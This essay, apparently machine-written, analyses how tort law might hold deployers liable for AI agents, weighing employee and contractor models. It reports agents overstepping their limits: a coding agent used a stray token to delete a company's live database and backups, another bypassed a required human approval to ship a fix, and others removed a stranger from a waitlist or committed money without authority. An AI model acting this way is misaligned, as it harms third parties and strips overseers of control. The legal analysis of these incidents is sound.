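# Which Legal Model of Delegation Fits Deployers of AI Agents

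## Delegation, liability and the deployer's choices

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions through tools with limited human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to write code, deal with customers, schedule work and pay suppliers. When one of those actions causes a loss, it may fall on the business that put the agent to work (the deployer), a company further up the supply chain, or whoever was harmed. Courts have to decide who bears it using rules developed for employees, hired firms and machines. The deployer is an obvious candidate, since it chose to delegate the task and expected to gain from it. But it may not have known what the agent would do, and lawyers disagree about how much that should matter.

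### From answering to acting

A chatbot produces text that a person decides how to use, while an agent can act on its own. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or other sensitive information. An agent can run a phishing campaign that a chatbot could only explain how to run.

An agent uses a language model to break a goal into steps and choose a tool for each one, such as a database query, a web browser or a payment service. Ordinary software carries out the action, using whatever passwords and permissions the agent has, and returns the result. The model then chooses the next step, or a different approach if the last one failed.

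*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a group of lawyers that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened, identifies autonomy, planning and tool use as the features that matter for liability. Because an agent acts autonomously, a person might not review a step before it happens. Because the model does its own planning, a person might never have written that step down either. The agent's tools limit the damage it can do, so an agent that can only read a calendar cannot wipe a database.

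In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental businesses rely on, along with the attached backups. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched the company's code, found an access token in a file unrelated to the job, and used it to delete the database and backups in a single call. The deletion took nine seconds, and the resulting crisis lasted 30 hours.

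In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Most lawyers think software cannot be an agent in this sense, so the term "AI agent" can mislead. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", at least "at present". An AI agent is therefore not legally liable itself, and a person or company has to pay any damages.

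### Who controls what

Several companies usually stand behind one agent. At PocketOS, Anthropic had developed the model, Cursor supplied the coding agent, PocketOS deployed it, and a fourth company, Railway, ran the infrastructure that held the database. IMDA's working group counted nine roles in all, including separate ones for companies that provide tools and for companies that coordinate multi-step work. For disputes about deployers, five will mostly do:

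| Party | What it controls | What lies outside its control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer (trains the model) | Training data and method, safety tests, limits on what the model will do | How others configure and instruct the model |
| Supplier (builds or sells the agent) | The system around the model: standing instructions, choice of tools, access controls, features for approval and logging | How the deployer uses the agent, and the quality of the deployer's data |
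| Deployer (puts the agent to work) | The choice of task, permissions to read, write or delete, extra guardrails, procedures for human review | Design flaws in the system, outages in other companies' tools |
| User (gives the instructions) | Goals and limits in the instructions, watching the work, approving steps where the system pauses for approval | The same design flaws and outages |
| Injured third party | Very little, apart from seeking a remedy | Everything above |

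These roles can overlap, since a firm that builds its own agent is both supplier and deployer. A firm that buys an agent off the shelf has less control over its design than a firm that commissions one. In a business, the user is normally an employee of the deployer. If that employee gives the agent a reckless instruction, no new legal theory is needed, because employers are already liable for their workers' carelessness on the job.

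Knowledge and control are also split between the developer and the deployer. The developer has the most control over the model's general behaviour but rarely sees the task, while the deployer knows the task, the premises and the people who might get hurt but can do little about the model. In eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, attributes the deletion to Cursor's controls on the agent, the broad permissions on Railway's tokens, and the backup arrangements. Crane had reasons to blame other companies, and the token was in PocketOS's own code, but the diagnosis is plausible because a tighter limit at any of several points might have stopped the deletion. Kolt discusses this under an older name, the "many hands problem". Each company can blame the others, and all of them can blame the agent's autonomy.

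### What an injured stranger has to prove

Companies in the chain can divide losses among themselves by contract, but generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it (a rule called privity). A stranger would instead sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

The most common tort is negligence, and it is easiest to see without any software. Suppose a courier company's driver reverses a van through a shop window. The shopkeeper has to establish four things:

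- Duty: the driver owed the shopkeeper reasonable care. Courts consider whether harm was foreseeable, how close the relationship was between the two sides, and sometimes wider policy.
- Breach: the driver fell short of that care, perhaps by not checking the mirrors.
- Causation: the careless reversing is what broke the window.
- Damage: the shopkeeper suffered a loss that the law compensates, can prove its amount, and can show that this type of harm was reasonably foreseeable. Lawyers call a loss that fails the last test too remote.

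The shopkeeper would probably rather sue the courier company than the driver, and could do so on two grounds. The company is directly liable if it was careless itself, for instance by hiring someone without a licence. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, call this primary liability, and give negligent selection and negligent supervision as its usual forms when someone delegates work. The company may also be vicariously liable, which means it pays for the driver's wrong because of their relationship, however well it chose and supervised the driver. Vicarious liability normally applies if the driver was an employee doing the job, but not if the driver was an independent contractor.

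Vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone else, such as a human driver. If software was driving, it is much less clear whose wrong the company would be answering for, because software owes nobody a duty of care.

Liability can also be strict rather than based on negligence, which means the claimant must prove causation and damage but not that the defendant was at fault. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owners had to pay without proof that they had been careless. Some liability for defective products is also strict. Vicarious liability is strict for the employer but usually depends on fault by the employee. To classify a liability rule for AI agents, one therefore has to know whose fault would count as well as whether the rule is strict or fault-based.

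### What a good rule would do

Two aims come up in nearly every discussion of liability for AI. Kolt names them as compensating people harmed by unsafe agents and deterrence, which means giving those who build and use agents an incentive to take more care. IMDA's group added accountability and innovation. Accountability is a matter of fairness, since liability traditionally falls on those who took on an obligation or were at fault. Innovation means leaving room for useful activity, because the group worried that heavy rules could hold back a useful technology.

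Compensating victims and treating defendants fairly can conflict. Someone whose business an agent has ruined wants a solvent defendant and a short trial, and strict liability serves those interests well. It is less fair to a defendant who did everything that anyone could have asked. Kolt proposes allocating liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to remedy it afterwards. This is sensible, but the two criteria will not always favour the same company. A small deployer may have set the agent's permissions but be unable to pay for the harm, while a developer with billions in revenue never knew that the task existed.

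The need to leave room for useful activity can also support either less or more liability for deployers. Some deployers who must pay for every accident will keep people on jobs that an agent would do more safely. But if deployers pay for their employees' mistakes and never for their agents', they have a legal reason to replace the employees, regardless of which is safer. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, object that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

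### Three precautions and their price

Deterrence makes sense only if the deployer can take useful precautions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, contains dozens of recommendations. Most of those for deployers concern least privilege, oversight or monitoring.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access and permissions that its task needs. A calendar assistant, for example, should see only the meetings of the person who asked. Somebody has to work out which permissions each task requires and review them when the task changes, and an agent that lacks a permission stops until it gets one. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation wants to avoid this "friction", so it gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and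 contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An intruder who breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments.

Oversight is human review or approval of an agent's actions, with power to stop them. A deployer might require a person's sign-off before an agent deletes critical records or resets a system. The Australian Signals Directorate insists that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Oversight adds wage costs and slows work. Gabison and Xian describe it as expensive in practice but still the gold standard in AI governance. IMDA's group heard of an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to authorise the change. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so approval would have had to wait until morning. The agent had the technical means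 to bypass the approval step, and it put the fix into the live product. An approval requirement is much stronger when least privilege also limits what the agent can do without approval.

Monitoring means recording and checking what an agent does, during the work and afterwards. For example, a deployer can log every tool call and have software raise an alert or pause the agent when the pattern of calls looks unusual. This takes storage, tools and people who can interpret the results. The logs are long, repetitive and badly structured, and agents can work faster than anyone can watch. At PocketOS, a person would have had nine seconds to read an alert and respond. Monitoring helps against harm that quick only if it triggers an automatic stop, though it can still show afterwards what happened.

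Before making these choices, a deployer decides whether to use an agent for the job at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. A business that followed this advice strictly would give up a fair amount of what suppliers offer.

### The warehouse case

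A hypothetical warehouse firm deploys a supplier's agent to clear a backlog of orders. While doing this, the agent uses an administrator credential that nobody meant it to use and shuts off a refrigeration unit that the firm shares with the business next door. The shutdown destroys $2 million of the neighbour's stock. The neighbour has no contract with anyone involved.

Both parts of this scenario are plausible. The misused credential is close to what happened at PocketOS. A stranger lost out in a case that ABC News reported and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) then described in an August notice. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The loss was small, but the other customer, like the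 warehouse's neighbour, had no say in it.

Any of the three precautions might have saved the stock. Narrower permissions would have kept the credential out of the agent's reach or made it useless for controlling the refrigeration. If equipment shutdowns had required a person's approval, the decision would have gone to someone who knew about the neighbour. Even slow monitoring could have worked, because chilled goods generally take hours to spoil, whereas a database takes seconds to delete.

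The case deliberately leaves some facts open. The firm's own staff may have left the credential where the agent could find it. The supplier may have promised that its product would block such a login, but the product failed to do so. Or both companies may have taken every precaution a sensible business would take, and the agent still found a route no one had thought of.

If the same shutdown instead injures one of the warehouse firm's own employees, the agent has acted no differently, but different legal rules apply. An employer owes its staff workplace safety duties that it does not owe to the business next door. In many places, an injured worker claims under a workers' compensation scheme, which pays without proof of fault and often rules out a negligence suit against the employer.

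The models differ in whose failures the firm must pay for and which harms it must cover. If courts treat the agent as an employee, the firm is liable for the agent's failures roughly as it would be for a forklift driver's. If they treat the supplier as an independent contractor, the firm is usually not liable for the supplier's failures. A non-delegable duty would make the firm liable for carelessness by anyone it gave the work to, while ordinary negligence law would make it liable only for its own. Some of these rules may cover an injured employee but not an injured neighbour.

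## Treating the agent as an employee

If one of the warehouse firm's own workers had carelessly shut off the refrigeration, the neighbour would have a fairly simple claim. The firm would be vicariously liable for the worker under the rule of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the superior answer"). Several scholars want courts or legislatures to apply this rule to AI agents, so that a business is liable for its software roughly as it is for its staff.

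### The rule for human workers

To hold a defendant liable as an employer, a claimant has to show that the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee, that the employee committed a tort, and that the tort was connected closely enough with the job. The American version of this rule, § 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), counts an agent as an employee if the principal (the person the agent acts for) has the right to direct the "manner and means" of the work, even if the principal never uses that right. A courier company that lets an experienced driver choose the route is still an employer, because it could dictate the route. Someone who hires a plumber is usually not an employer, because they are entitled to a working tap but not to direct how the plumber does the repair.

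Many workers fall between employee and independent contractor. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) lists the factors that Canadian courts weigh: how much the hirer controls the work, who provides the equipment, whether the worker can hire helpers, how much the worker has invested and stands to lose, and whether the worker can make a profit. No single factor is decisive, but together they help a judge decide whether the worker is really running a separate business.

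An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort. If the courier's driver took reasonable care and the van still hit the shop window, the company is not vicariously liable. This requirement is easy to overlook because nobody doubts that human workers can commit torts.

Section 7.07 counts assigned work, and any other conduct under the employer's control, as part of the job. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. State courts can adopt this wording as their own law, as the Arizona Supreme Court did in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*.

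The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). A congregation elder, who earned his living from a cleaning business, had raped a family friend, and she sued the congregation. In such claims, English judges first ask whether the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer was employment or something akin to it. They then ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with the wrongdoer's authorised activities that one can fairly regard it as done in the course of the job. The elder's role was close enough to employment, but the congregation won at the second stage because he was not acting as an elder when he attacked the woman at his home. According to *A Grand Unified Theory for the “Close Connection Test” in Vicarious Liability Cases*, the court meant the second-stage test to cover all cases, including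 sexual abuse, so it would also govern a careless shutdown.

An unauthorised and even pointless act can still fall within the job. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), which Huberman discusses, a drunk Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason. The ship fell against the dock and damaged it. Nobody could have foreseen this particular act, and it did not benefit the Coast Guard. The court still held the government liable, because seamen regularly crossed the dock drunk and accidents of this sort were characteristic of running a ship. The approach in *Bushey* would be easier to apply to software than § 7.07, because it depends on the risks of the activity and not on what the worker intended.

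### Control, profit and spreading the loss

Lawyers have traditionally offered several justifications for making a blameless employer pay. Liability gives the employer a reason to hire, train, supervise and discipline its employees well. The employer profits from the work, so it seems fair that it should also pay for the accidents the work tends to produce. It can usually buy insurance and recover the premium through slightly higher prices, which spreads a ruinous loss across many customers. The injured person can also sue someone who is able to pay, which many employees are not.

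Courts do not hold an employer liable merely because it can pay. *Vicarious liability*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, notes that in *BXB* a religious organisation's greater wealth did not justify extending the rule beyond its principled limits. The Supreme Court of Canada similarly warned against turning employers into involuntary insurers in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999). It held a children's care home liable for a worker's sexual abuse because the job, which gave him private and parent-like authority over the children, had materially increased the risk. In a companion case, it found a recreational club not liable because the club's staff normally saw children in groups and in public. An employer is therefore liable for harm from risks it created by giving a particular person a particular job. Extending the rule to AI agents requires showing that deploying one creates risk in a comparable way.

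### The case for including software

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has made the fullest case for treating the agent as an employee. A corporation can act only through someone or something else. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he explains that corporate law counts employees' conduct as the corporation's own because the corporation controls that conduct and benefits from it. Corporations also control and benefit from the algorithms they run, so he thinks that what those algorithms do should count as the corporation's conduct on the same terms.

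*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) defines a corporation as "employing" an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. Under this definition, the corporation is liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as it would be for harm caused by a human employee. The control condition excludes a firm that looks up a route on a free map site, since the firm benefits from the site's algorithm but has almost no control over it. The benefit condition excludes a data centre that might be able to switch off a customer's agent, because the customer gets the benefit of the agent's work.

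Diamantis reports that some corporations are already automating parts of their business to limit their liability. Victims of machines also have a harder time in court. In 2015 a robot at a car plant entered an area where it was not supposed to be and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Because he could not simply allege that one of them had killed her, he had to look for an earlier careless act that had led to her death. When Diamantis wrote about the case, none of the remaining defendants had settled.

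Lim and Morgan (2024) argue in *Tort Law and AI* that tort law should be neutral between an old and a new way of working that carry the same level of risk. It should not push a business towards either, and victims should not lose rights because the business changed its method. This is probably the most persuasive argument for the employee model, because it does not depend on AI agents being especially dangerous or having anything like a mind. A warehouse that replaces ten clerks with an agent still processes orders and could still injure its neighbours.

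Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the traditional reasons for holding employers liable apply more strongly to AI than to people. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) describes AI agents as "inherently insolvent". A careless employee might have savings or a house, but software owns nothing, so a victim who cannot recover money from the business behind it gets nothing. Liability would also encourage that business to choose, train and monitor its agents carefully.

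In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed something similar without calling software an employee. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, recommended that a business using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it to the same extent as for the helper. Liability would therefore depend on each country's existing rules for human helpers. German tort law, for example, lets an employer escape liability for a worker's wrong by proving that it selected and supervised the worker with care, so a victim would have less protection in Germany than in a country where the employer has no such defence.

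### Who would the employer be?

A deployer has more power over an AI agent than most employers have over their employees. It can write the agent's instructions, log every tool call, and stop the agent halfway through a task. But it often cannot tell why the agent chose a particular step, and other companies have shaped much of how the agent works. *AI Agents are not ready* treats this shared influence as an objection to the whole analogy. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape how an AI agent behaves.

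Lior would hold liable whoever was most able to affect the agent's actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in a technology's life that will often be the designer or manufacturer, but as use spreads it becomes more likely to be the operator or owner. If several companies shared control, Lior would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Huberman sees arguments for choosing either users or distributors and leaves the choice to policy. The employee analogy therefore supports holding someone liable for the agent but is less helpful in deciding whom. The deployer should usually qualify under any of these approaches when the agent runs on the deployer's systems, with the deployer's credentials and on the deployer's orders.

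*AI Agents are not ready* raises two more problems. It argues that an AI agent cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that a human agent owes the principal, and that the threat of liability cannot deter software. Huberman has a good answer about loyalty: the law imposes such duties because human agents have their own interests, which might tempt them, and software has none. The loss of deterrence matters more. A forklift driver has personal reasons to be careful, including the prospect of dismissal or a lawsuit, and the employer benefits from that caution without having to supply it. Kolt adds that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives and monitoring, might not work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly. A deployer therefore has to supply all the caution itself, which is a reason to hold the deployer liable but also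 a reason to doubt that software is much like an employee.

### The taskforce's objection

Everything so far assumes that an AI agent can commit a tort. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that an AI agent cannot, in a legal statement on harms that AI causes without anyone intending them. *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (Fountain Court, 2026) describes the taskforce as a LawtechUK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice. The taskforce clarifies how English law applies to new technology, and is chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. Six barristers wrote the statement after a public consultation.

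*AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises the reasoning. One party can be vicariously liable only for the conduct of another legal person who is itself liable for the harm. An AI is not a legal person and cannot be liable for anything, so there is no liability for the deployer to take over. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) draws the same conclusion for lawyers who handle injury claims.

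The taskforce left open two routes to liability. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI tool carelessly. A business that owes someone a non-delegable duty may also be liable if an AI causes a breach of that duty.

This looks correct as a description of English law. In *BXB* the UK Supreme Court emphasised that vicarious liability is not personal liability and does not rest on any duty the defendant owed the claimant. The duty belongs to the wrongdoer, and software has no duties. The American text gives the same result. Section 7.07 requires a tort by an employee, who must be an agent, and the American Law Institute allows only a person to be an agent. An AI agent therefore does not qualify, even if the deployer controls everything it does.

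The statement does not bind any court, but it will probably carry weight, because courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. The taskforce was describing the law, and HSF Kramer points out in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* that proposing reforms on policy grounds is outside its role. The wider expert group that LawtechUK lists includes Ryan Abbott, a law professor who has argued that courts should treat some computers as wrongdoers. One can therefore accept that an AI cannot commit a tort today and still think the law should find some way around the problem.

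### Attributing the act

The taskforce relies on the view that an employer takes over the employee's liability. Some theorists think instead that the employer takes over the employee's act. A court would treat the employer as having done what the employee did, and then ask whether that was a wrong. If a deployer only has to take over the agent's act, it may not matter that software has no duties or liabilities.

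Huberman discusses two versions. Robert Stevens holds that the law attributes both the employee's wrongful act and the resulting liability to the employer. Ernest Weinrib goes further and treats the employer and employee as a composite, an employer acting through an employee. A well-known difficulty for Weinrib is that an employer can, in principle, recover the damages from the careless employee, which would be odd if the employer had committed the wrong itself. This difficulty doesn't arise for AI agents because nobody can recover damages from software, and Huberman finds the composite view especially apt for them.

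Huberman proposes classifying autonomous machines as "pure legal agents", a term taken from Samir Chopra and Laurence White. A pure legal agent has no legal personality, so it cannot sue or be sued and owns and owes nothing, but its actions can have legal consequences for its deployer. The proposal adapts each element of the rule on employers' liability by replacing employment with deployment. The machine must behave in a way that would be tortious, it must be acting for a deployer, and the harm must come from a risk characteristic of the task.

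Ordinary agency begins with the agent's consent. Huberman explains why a machine can be an agent without consenting, using an argument similar to the one about loyalty. People have purposes of their own, so they become agents only by agreeing to serve someone else's. A machine doesn't need to agree because it has no other purposes to give up.

Huberman admits that treating the machine as an actor is a legal fiction, and defends it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Someone playing chess against a computer does best to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, because working out its next move from the code would be hopeless. In the same way, a court can judge whether a machine drove or acted carelessly without deciding whether it has beliefs or conducting a long inquiry into its design.

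The law already attributes some of what software does to those who deploy it. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms. Lior gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

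These examples are of limited help because a contract or promise binds a company according to what the other side reasonably understood, whether or not anyone was careless. In a negligence case, attribution treats the agent's act as the deployer's but does not show that the act was careless. Suppose a court treats the warehouse firm as having shut off the refrigeration. The firm will reply that it used a well-tested agent, set sensible limits and had no warning of trouble. If the court accepts that as a defence, the case becomes an ordinary negligence claim about the firm's precautions. For attribution to make a difference, the court has to ignore those precautions and ask whether a person would have been careless to shut off the refrigeration by hand. That would be a big step for an English judge after *BXB*, and it would amount to creating a new form of liability under an existing name.

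### Legislating

A legislature could take the same step openly. Lim and Morgan accept that an AI has no legal personality and cannot commit a tort, and propose a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI in commercial settings. A statute could make a business liable for harm caused by its AI agent wherever it would have been liable if an employee had caused the harm. Parliament could pass it without a theory of machine action, and could exclude private uses, such as an individual using an agent to plan a holiday.

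The statute would still be hard to draft, because it would have to define which systems it covers, which company counts as the deployer and what standard of conduct applies. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis 2023) sets out criteria for any such scheme, including good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and encouragement for explainable software, and concludes that most available models fail them. Diamantis's earlier *Algorithms Acting Badly* also warned that the US Congress was unlikely to act promptly. Legislation is the cleaner answer to the taskforce's objection, but no such statute has been passed, so a neighbour with $2 million of spoiled stock could not yet sue under one.

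### When is software careless?

The agent's conduct must be judged against some standard, because otherwise a deployer would pay for every loss its agent caused. Huberman rejects that as absolute liability, which is harsher than the rule for employees and foreign to tort law. The obvious standard is how a careful human would have acted. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and injures a pedestrian has driven negligently if a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign and avoided the collision.

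Huberman describes Abbott's comparison of three crane accidents. In the first, a human operator misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by, which a court would treat as negligence. In the second, the operator does everything right but the crane is defective and tips over, which makes it a product liability case. In the third, a computer operates the crane and misjudges the spot. Existing law would treat this like the defective crane, but Abbott thinks it is more like the human operator's mistake, because the computer has taken over the operator's job and made the same sort of error.

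Judging the machine by its conduct would also be cheaper, because anyone can understand that a car should not cross the centre line. A product liability case about software can require experts on algorithms and sensor data, which Jeffrey Gurney, another scholar Huberman cites, considers unsuitable for everyday road accidents.

Negligence law could judge an AI agent by its conduct, since it already depends little on people's states of mind. A clumsy or forgetful driver has to meet the same standard as everyone else. Ayres and Balkin build on this, arguing that subjective standards exist largely to protect human liberty, for instance so that fear of a lawsuit does not stop people from speaking, and that AI programs have no such liberty to protect. Where a tort requires intention, they would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or else require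 reasonable care from the people who design and run it. An agent that does a fiduciary's job, such as managing someone's money, would have to meet the fiduciary's higher standard.

The European expert group would also have started with the human standard, but would have switched to the performance of comparable available technology once machines outperformed people. This sounds reasonable, since a hospital should not escape liability for a bad diagnostic system just because doctors used to be worse. But it would bring back the expert evidence that the human standard avoids, and agents change so quickly that the parties could argue at length about which systems were comparable. Many agents also run on the same few models and may share the same flaws. If every comparable system would have made the same mistake, someone harmed by an agent could lose a case that a victim of human carelessness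 would win.

An agent might also be safer than people overall but occasionally make a mistake that almost any person would have avoided. Under the human standard, the deployer is liable for that mistake. This is a little harsh on the deployer, but employers are in the same position. If a driver with a spotless twenty-year record crashes through carelessness, the driver is still negligent, and the employer cannot use that record to avoid liability.

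Many of an agent's errors are easy to judge because no human worker would make them. If an agent reads a phone number as a quantity and orders several million pallets, it has plainly fallen short of what a careful clerk would do. An agent's speed need not make it harder to compare with a human worker either. No engineer could have searched PocketOS's code and deleted its database as fast as the coding agent did, but a careful engineer who found an access token meant for something else would surely not have used it on a live database without checking with anyone.

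The comparison fails when the software does something that has no human equivalent. Ayres and Balkin discuss a language model that is asked about someone's crimes and lists offences that never happened. Under the law, a journalist should research a story before publishing it. A language model predicts text, so it makes little sense to ask how carefully it researched the story. They think a defective product is the better analogy, so that liability depends on whether the designers took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing. A court that takes this approach is judging the designers' precautions and no longer applies the employee model.

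A similar problem arises with harm that builds up over many decisions. A lending agent could make a million decisions that a sensible loan officer might also make, and still turn down one group of applicants too often. Comparing any one decision with a human's would miss this, but comparing the agent's overall results with those of other systems might catch it. The most workable rule is probably to use the human standard wherever a person could have done the task in much the same way, and to compare the agent with similar systems otherwise. The employee model therefore fits tasks that people used to do better than tasks that only software can do.

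### The neighbour's claim

The warehouse case should suit the model well because people have always cleared backlogs of orders. If a legislature adopted the model, the case would satisfy Diamantis's conditions, since the firm gave the agent its task, could restrict or stop it, and stood to gain from the work. The shutdown happened while the agent was processing the firm's orders, although the firm could argue that the agent acted outside its scope by using an unauthorised credential.

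The main dispute would be over whether the agent was careless. A careful worker who found an administrator's login while processing orders would not normally use it, and would certainly find out what a refrigeration unit was cooling before turning it off. Not knowing what a unit cools is itself a reason to leave it running, so it should not help the firm much to object that a worker on the premises would have known about the neighbour, while the agent had only the data in front of it. The neighbour would probably win the full $2 million without having to show how the agent got access to the login, even if the firm had taken every sensible precaution. An employer is liable in the same way when a well-trained employee is careless once.

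The firm would not lose every such case. If the building's official plans wrongly marked the unit as disused, and a careful worker would have relied on them and switched it off, there would be no carelessness for the firm to be liable for. The neighbour would have to claim against whoever drew up the plans.

Without new legislation, an English court that followed the taskforce would uphold the neighbour's claim for vicarious liability only if someone at the firm had been careless. If an employee had left the credential unsecured, for example, the firm would be vicariously liable for that employee in the ordinary way.

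The employee model would often change little for the injured worker. Where workers' compensation replaces a negligence suit against the employer, the worker's claim is the same whether the agent counts as a careless colleague or a faulty machine. The worker could still sue other companies, as Wanda Holbrook's husband did, and might argue that the supplier controlled the agent closely enough to count as its employer too. The supplier would answer that it sold the warehouse a service and left the warehouse to run its own business.

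## Treating the agent or its supplier as an independent contractor

Suppose the warehouse firm had hired an outside company to service the refrigeration, and that company's engineer had carelessly shut off the shared unit. The neighbour would normally have to sue that company, not the warehouse firm, because a hirer is usually not liable for the torts of an independent contractor. Deployers would benefit considerably if courts applied the same rule to AI agents.

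### The rule and its reasons

The American Law Institute included this rule in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) and kept it in the *Restatement (Third)* (2012). English law has the same rule. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank was not vicariously liable for sexual assaults by a doctor it paid to examine job applicants. The doctor had other clients, carried his own insurance and could turn work down.

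A contractor decides how to do the job and generally knows more about it than the hirer does, so it is better placed to prevent accidents. It can also insure against them and add the premium to its price. The hirer then pays part of the cost of the risk through that price, but doesn't have to defend a lawsuit.

The contractor's ability to pay also mattered. Cunningham-Parmeter, in *When Amazon Drivers Kill* (2024), explains that judges in the industrial era used control partly to separate servants, who could rarely pay a judgment, from contractors, who often could. Contractors tended to serve several clients, and many were wealthier than the people who hired them. They had money to lose in a lawsuit, which gave them a reason to be careful. The rule was acceptable to victims because they could usually recover damages from the contractor.

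### When the hirer pays anyway

The Restatements of Torts list several exceptions. Two of them, negligent selection and retained control, make the hirer liable for its own carelessness. The exceptions for unusually dangerous work and apparent agency make the hirer liable for the contractor's carelessness, even if the hirer did nothing wrong.

A hirer is liable for negligent selection if it fails to take reasonable care to choose a competent contractor for work that could physically harm someone. For example, a builder could be liable for hiring a crane operator without checking for a licence. A deployer would have to check the supplier's record and test the agent before giving it access to anything important. The claimant must also show that a proper check would have revealed the problem, which will often be difficult because an agent can work well for thousands of customers, pass every sensible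 test, and still make a rare and disastrous mistake.

The retained-control exception applies to a hirer who keeps control over part of the work and fails to use that control with reasonable care. Under the official commentary to the *Restatement (Second)*, the hirer must keep some control over how the contractor does the work. A general right to stop the job, inspect its progress or receive reports is not enough. A deployer who only reads an agent's logs would therefore probably fall outside the exception. A deployer who insists on approving each database deletion would probably fall within it, and would be liable for approving one carelessly.

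Unusually dangerous work includes blasting and jobs that need special precautions, such as digging a trench beside a busy pavement. The hirer is liable for the contractor's negligence in such work, and lawyers often call the hirer's duty non-delegable. Ordinary order processing would not qualify, but running a chemical plant might.

Apparent agency covers people who accept a service in the reasonable belief that the hirer is providing it. A patient in an emergency department usually assumes that the doctors work for the hospital, so the hospital can be liable for a doctor's carelessness even if the doctor is a contractor. A customer who deals with an AI agent operating under a company's name could make a similar argument, but a stranger who never accepted any service could not.

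These rules concern physical harm, including damage to goods, so they would cover spoiled stock. Someone who has lost only money, perhaps because an agent cancelled their bookings, might have to rely on other parts of the law.

### Software as the contractor

The contractor model can treat either the software or the company that supplies it as the contractor. The argument for treating the software as the contractor begins with the fact that people ask an agent for a result and let it work out how to get it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares this to hiring a contractor. Under the control test in agency law, someone who specifies only the result is generally not liable for how the contractor achieves it.

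Yao sorts interactions between people and AI by who does the planning. Someone who controls software step by step is using a tool, and ordinary product liability applies. A lawyer who files a brief citing cases that a chatbot invented is more like a professional relying on a consultant, so liability depends on how clearly the system disclosed its uncertainty and whether the lawyer checked the cases. The contractor comparison applies when a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao calls it "autonomous drift" when the agent abandons that goal for another, and would then hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

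A single incident can include several of these interactions, so Yao would have courts use the agent's log to classify each harmful step. The court would ask whether a person had set a goal and whether a chain of subgoals and tool calls connected it to the step. It would also ask whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party.

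Yao's main example is a March 2026 *New York Times* report that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not afford it, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access to Davos should not authorise a five-figure commitment, and that liability should fall on the "developer or deployer" that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to spend, however, might share the blame.

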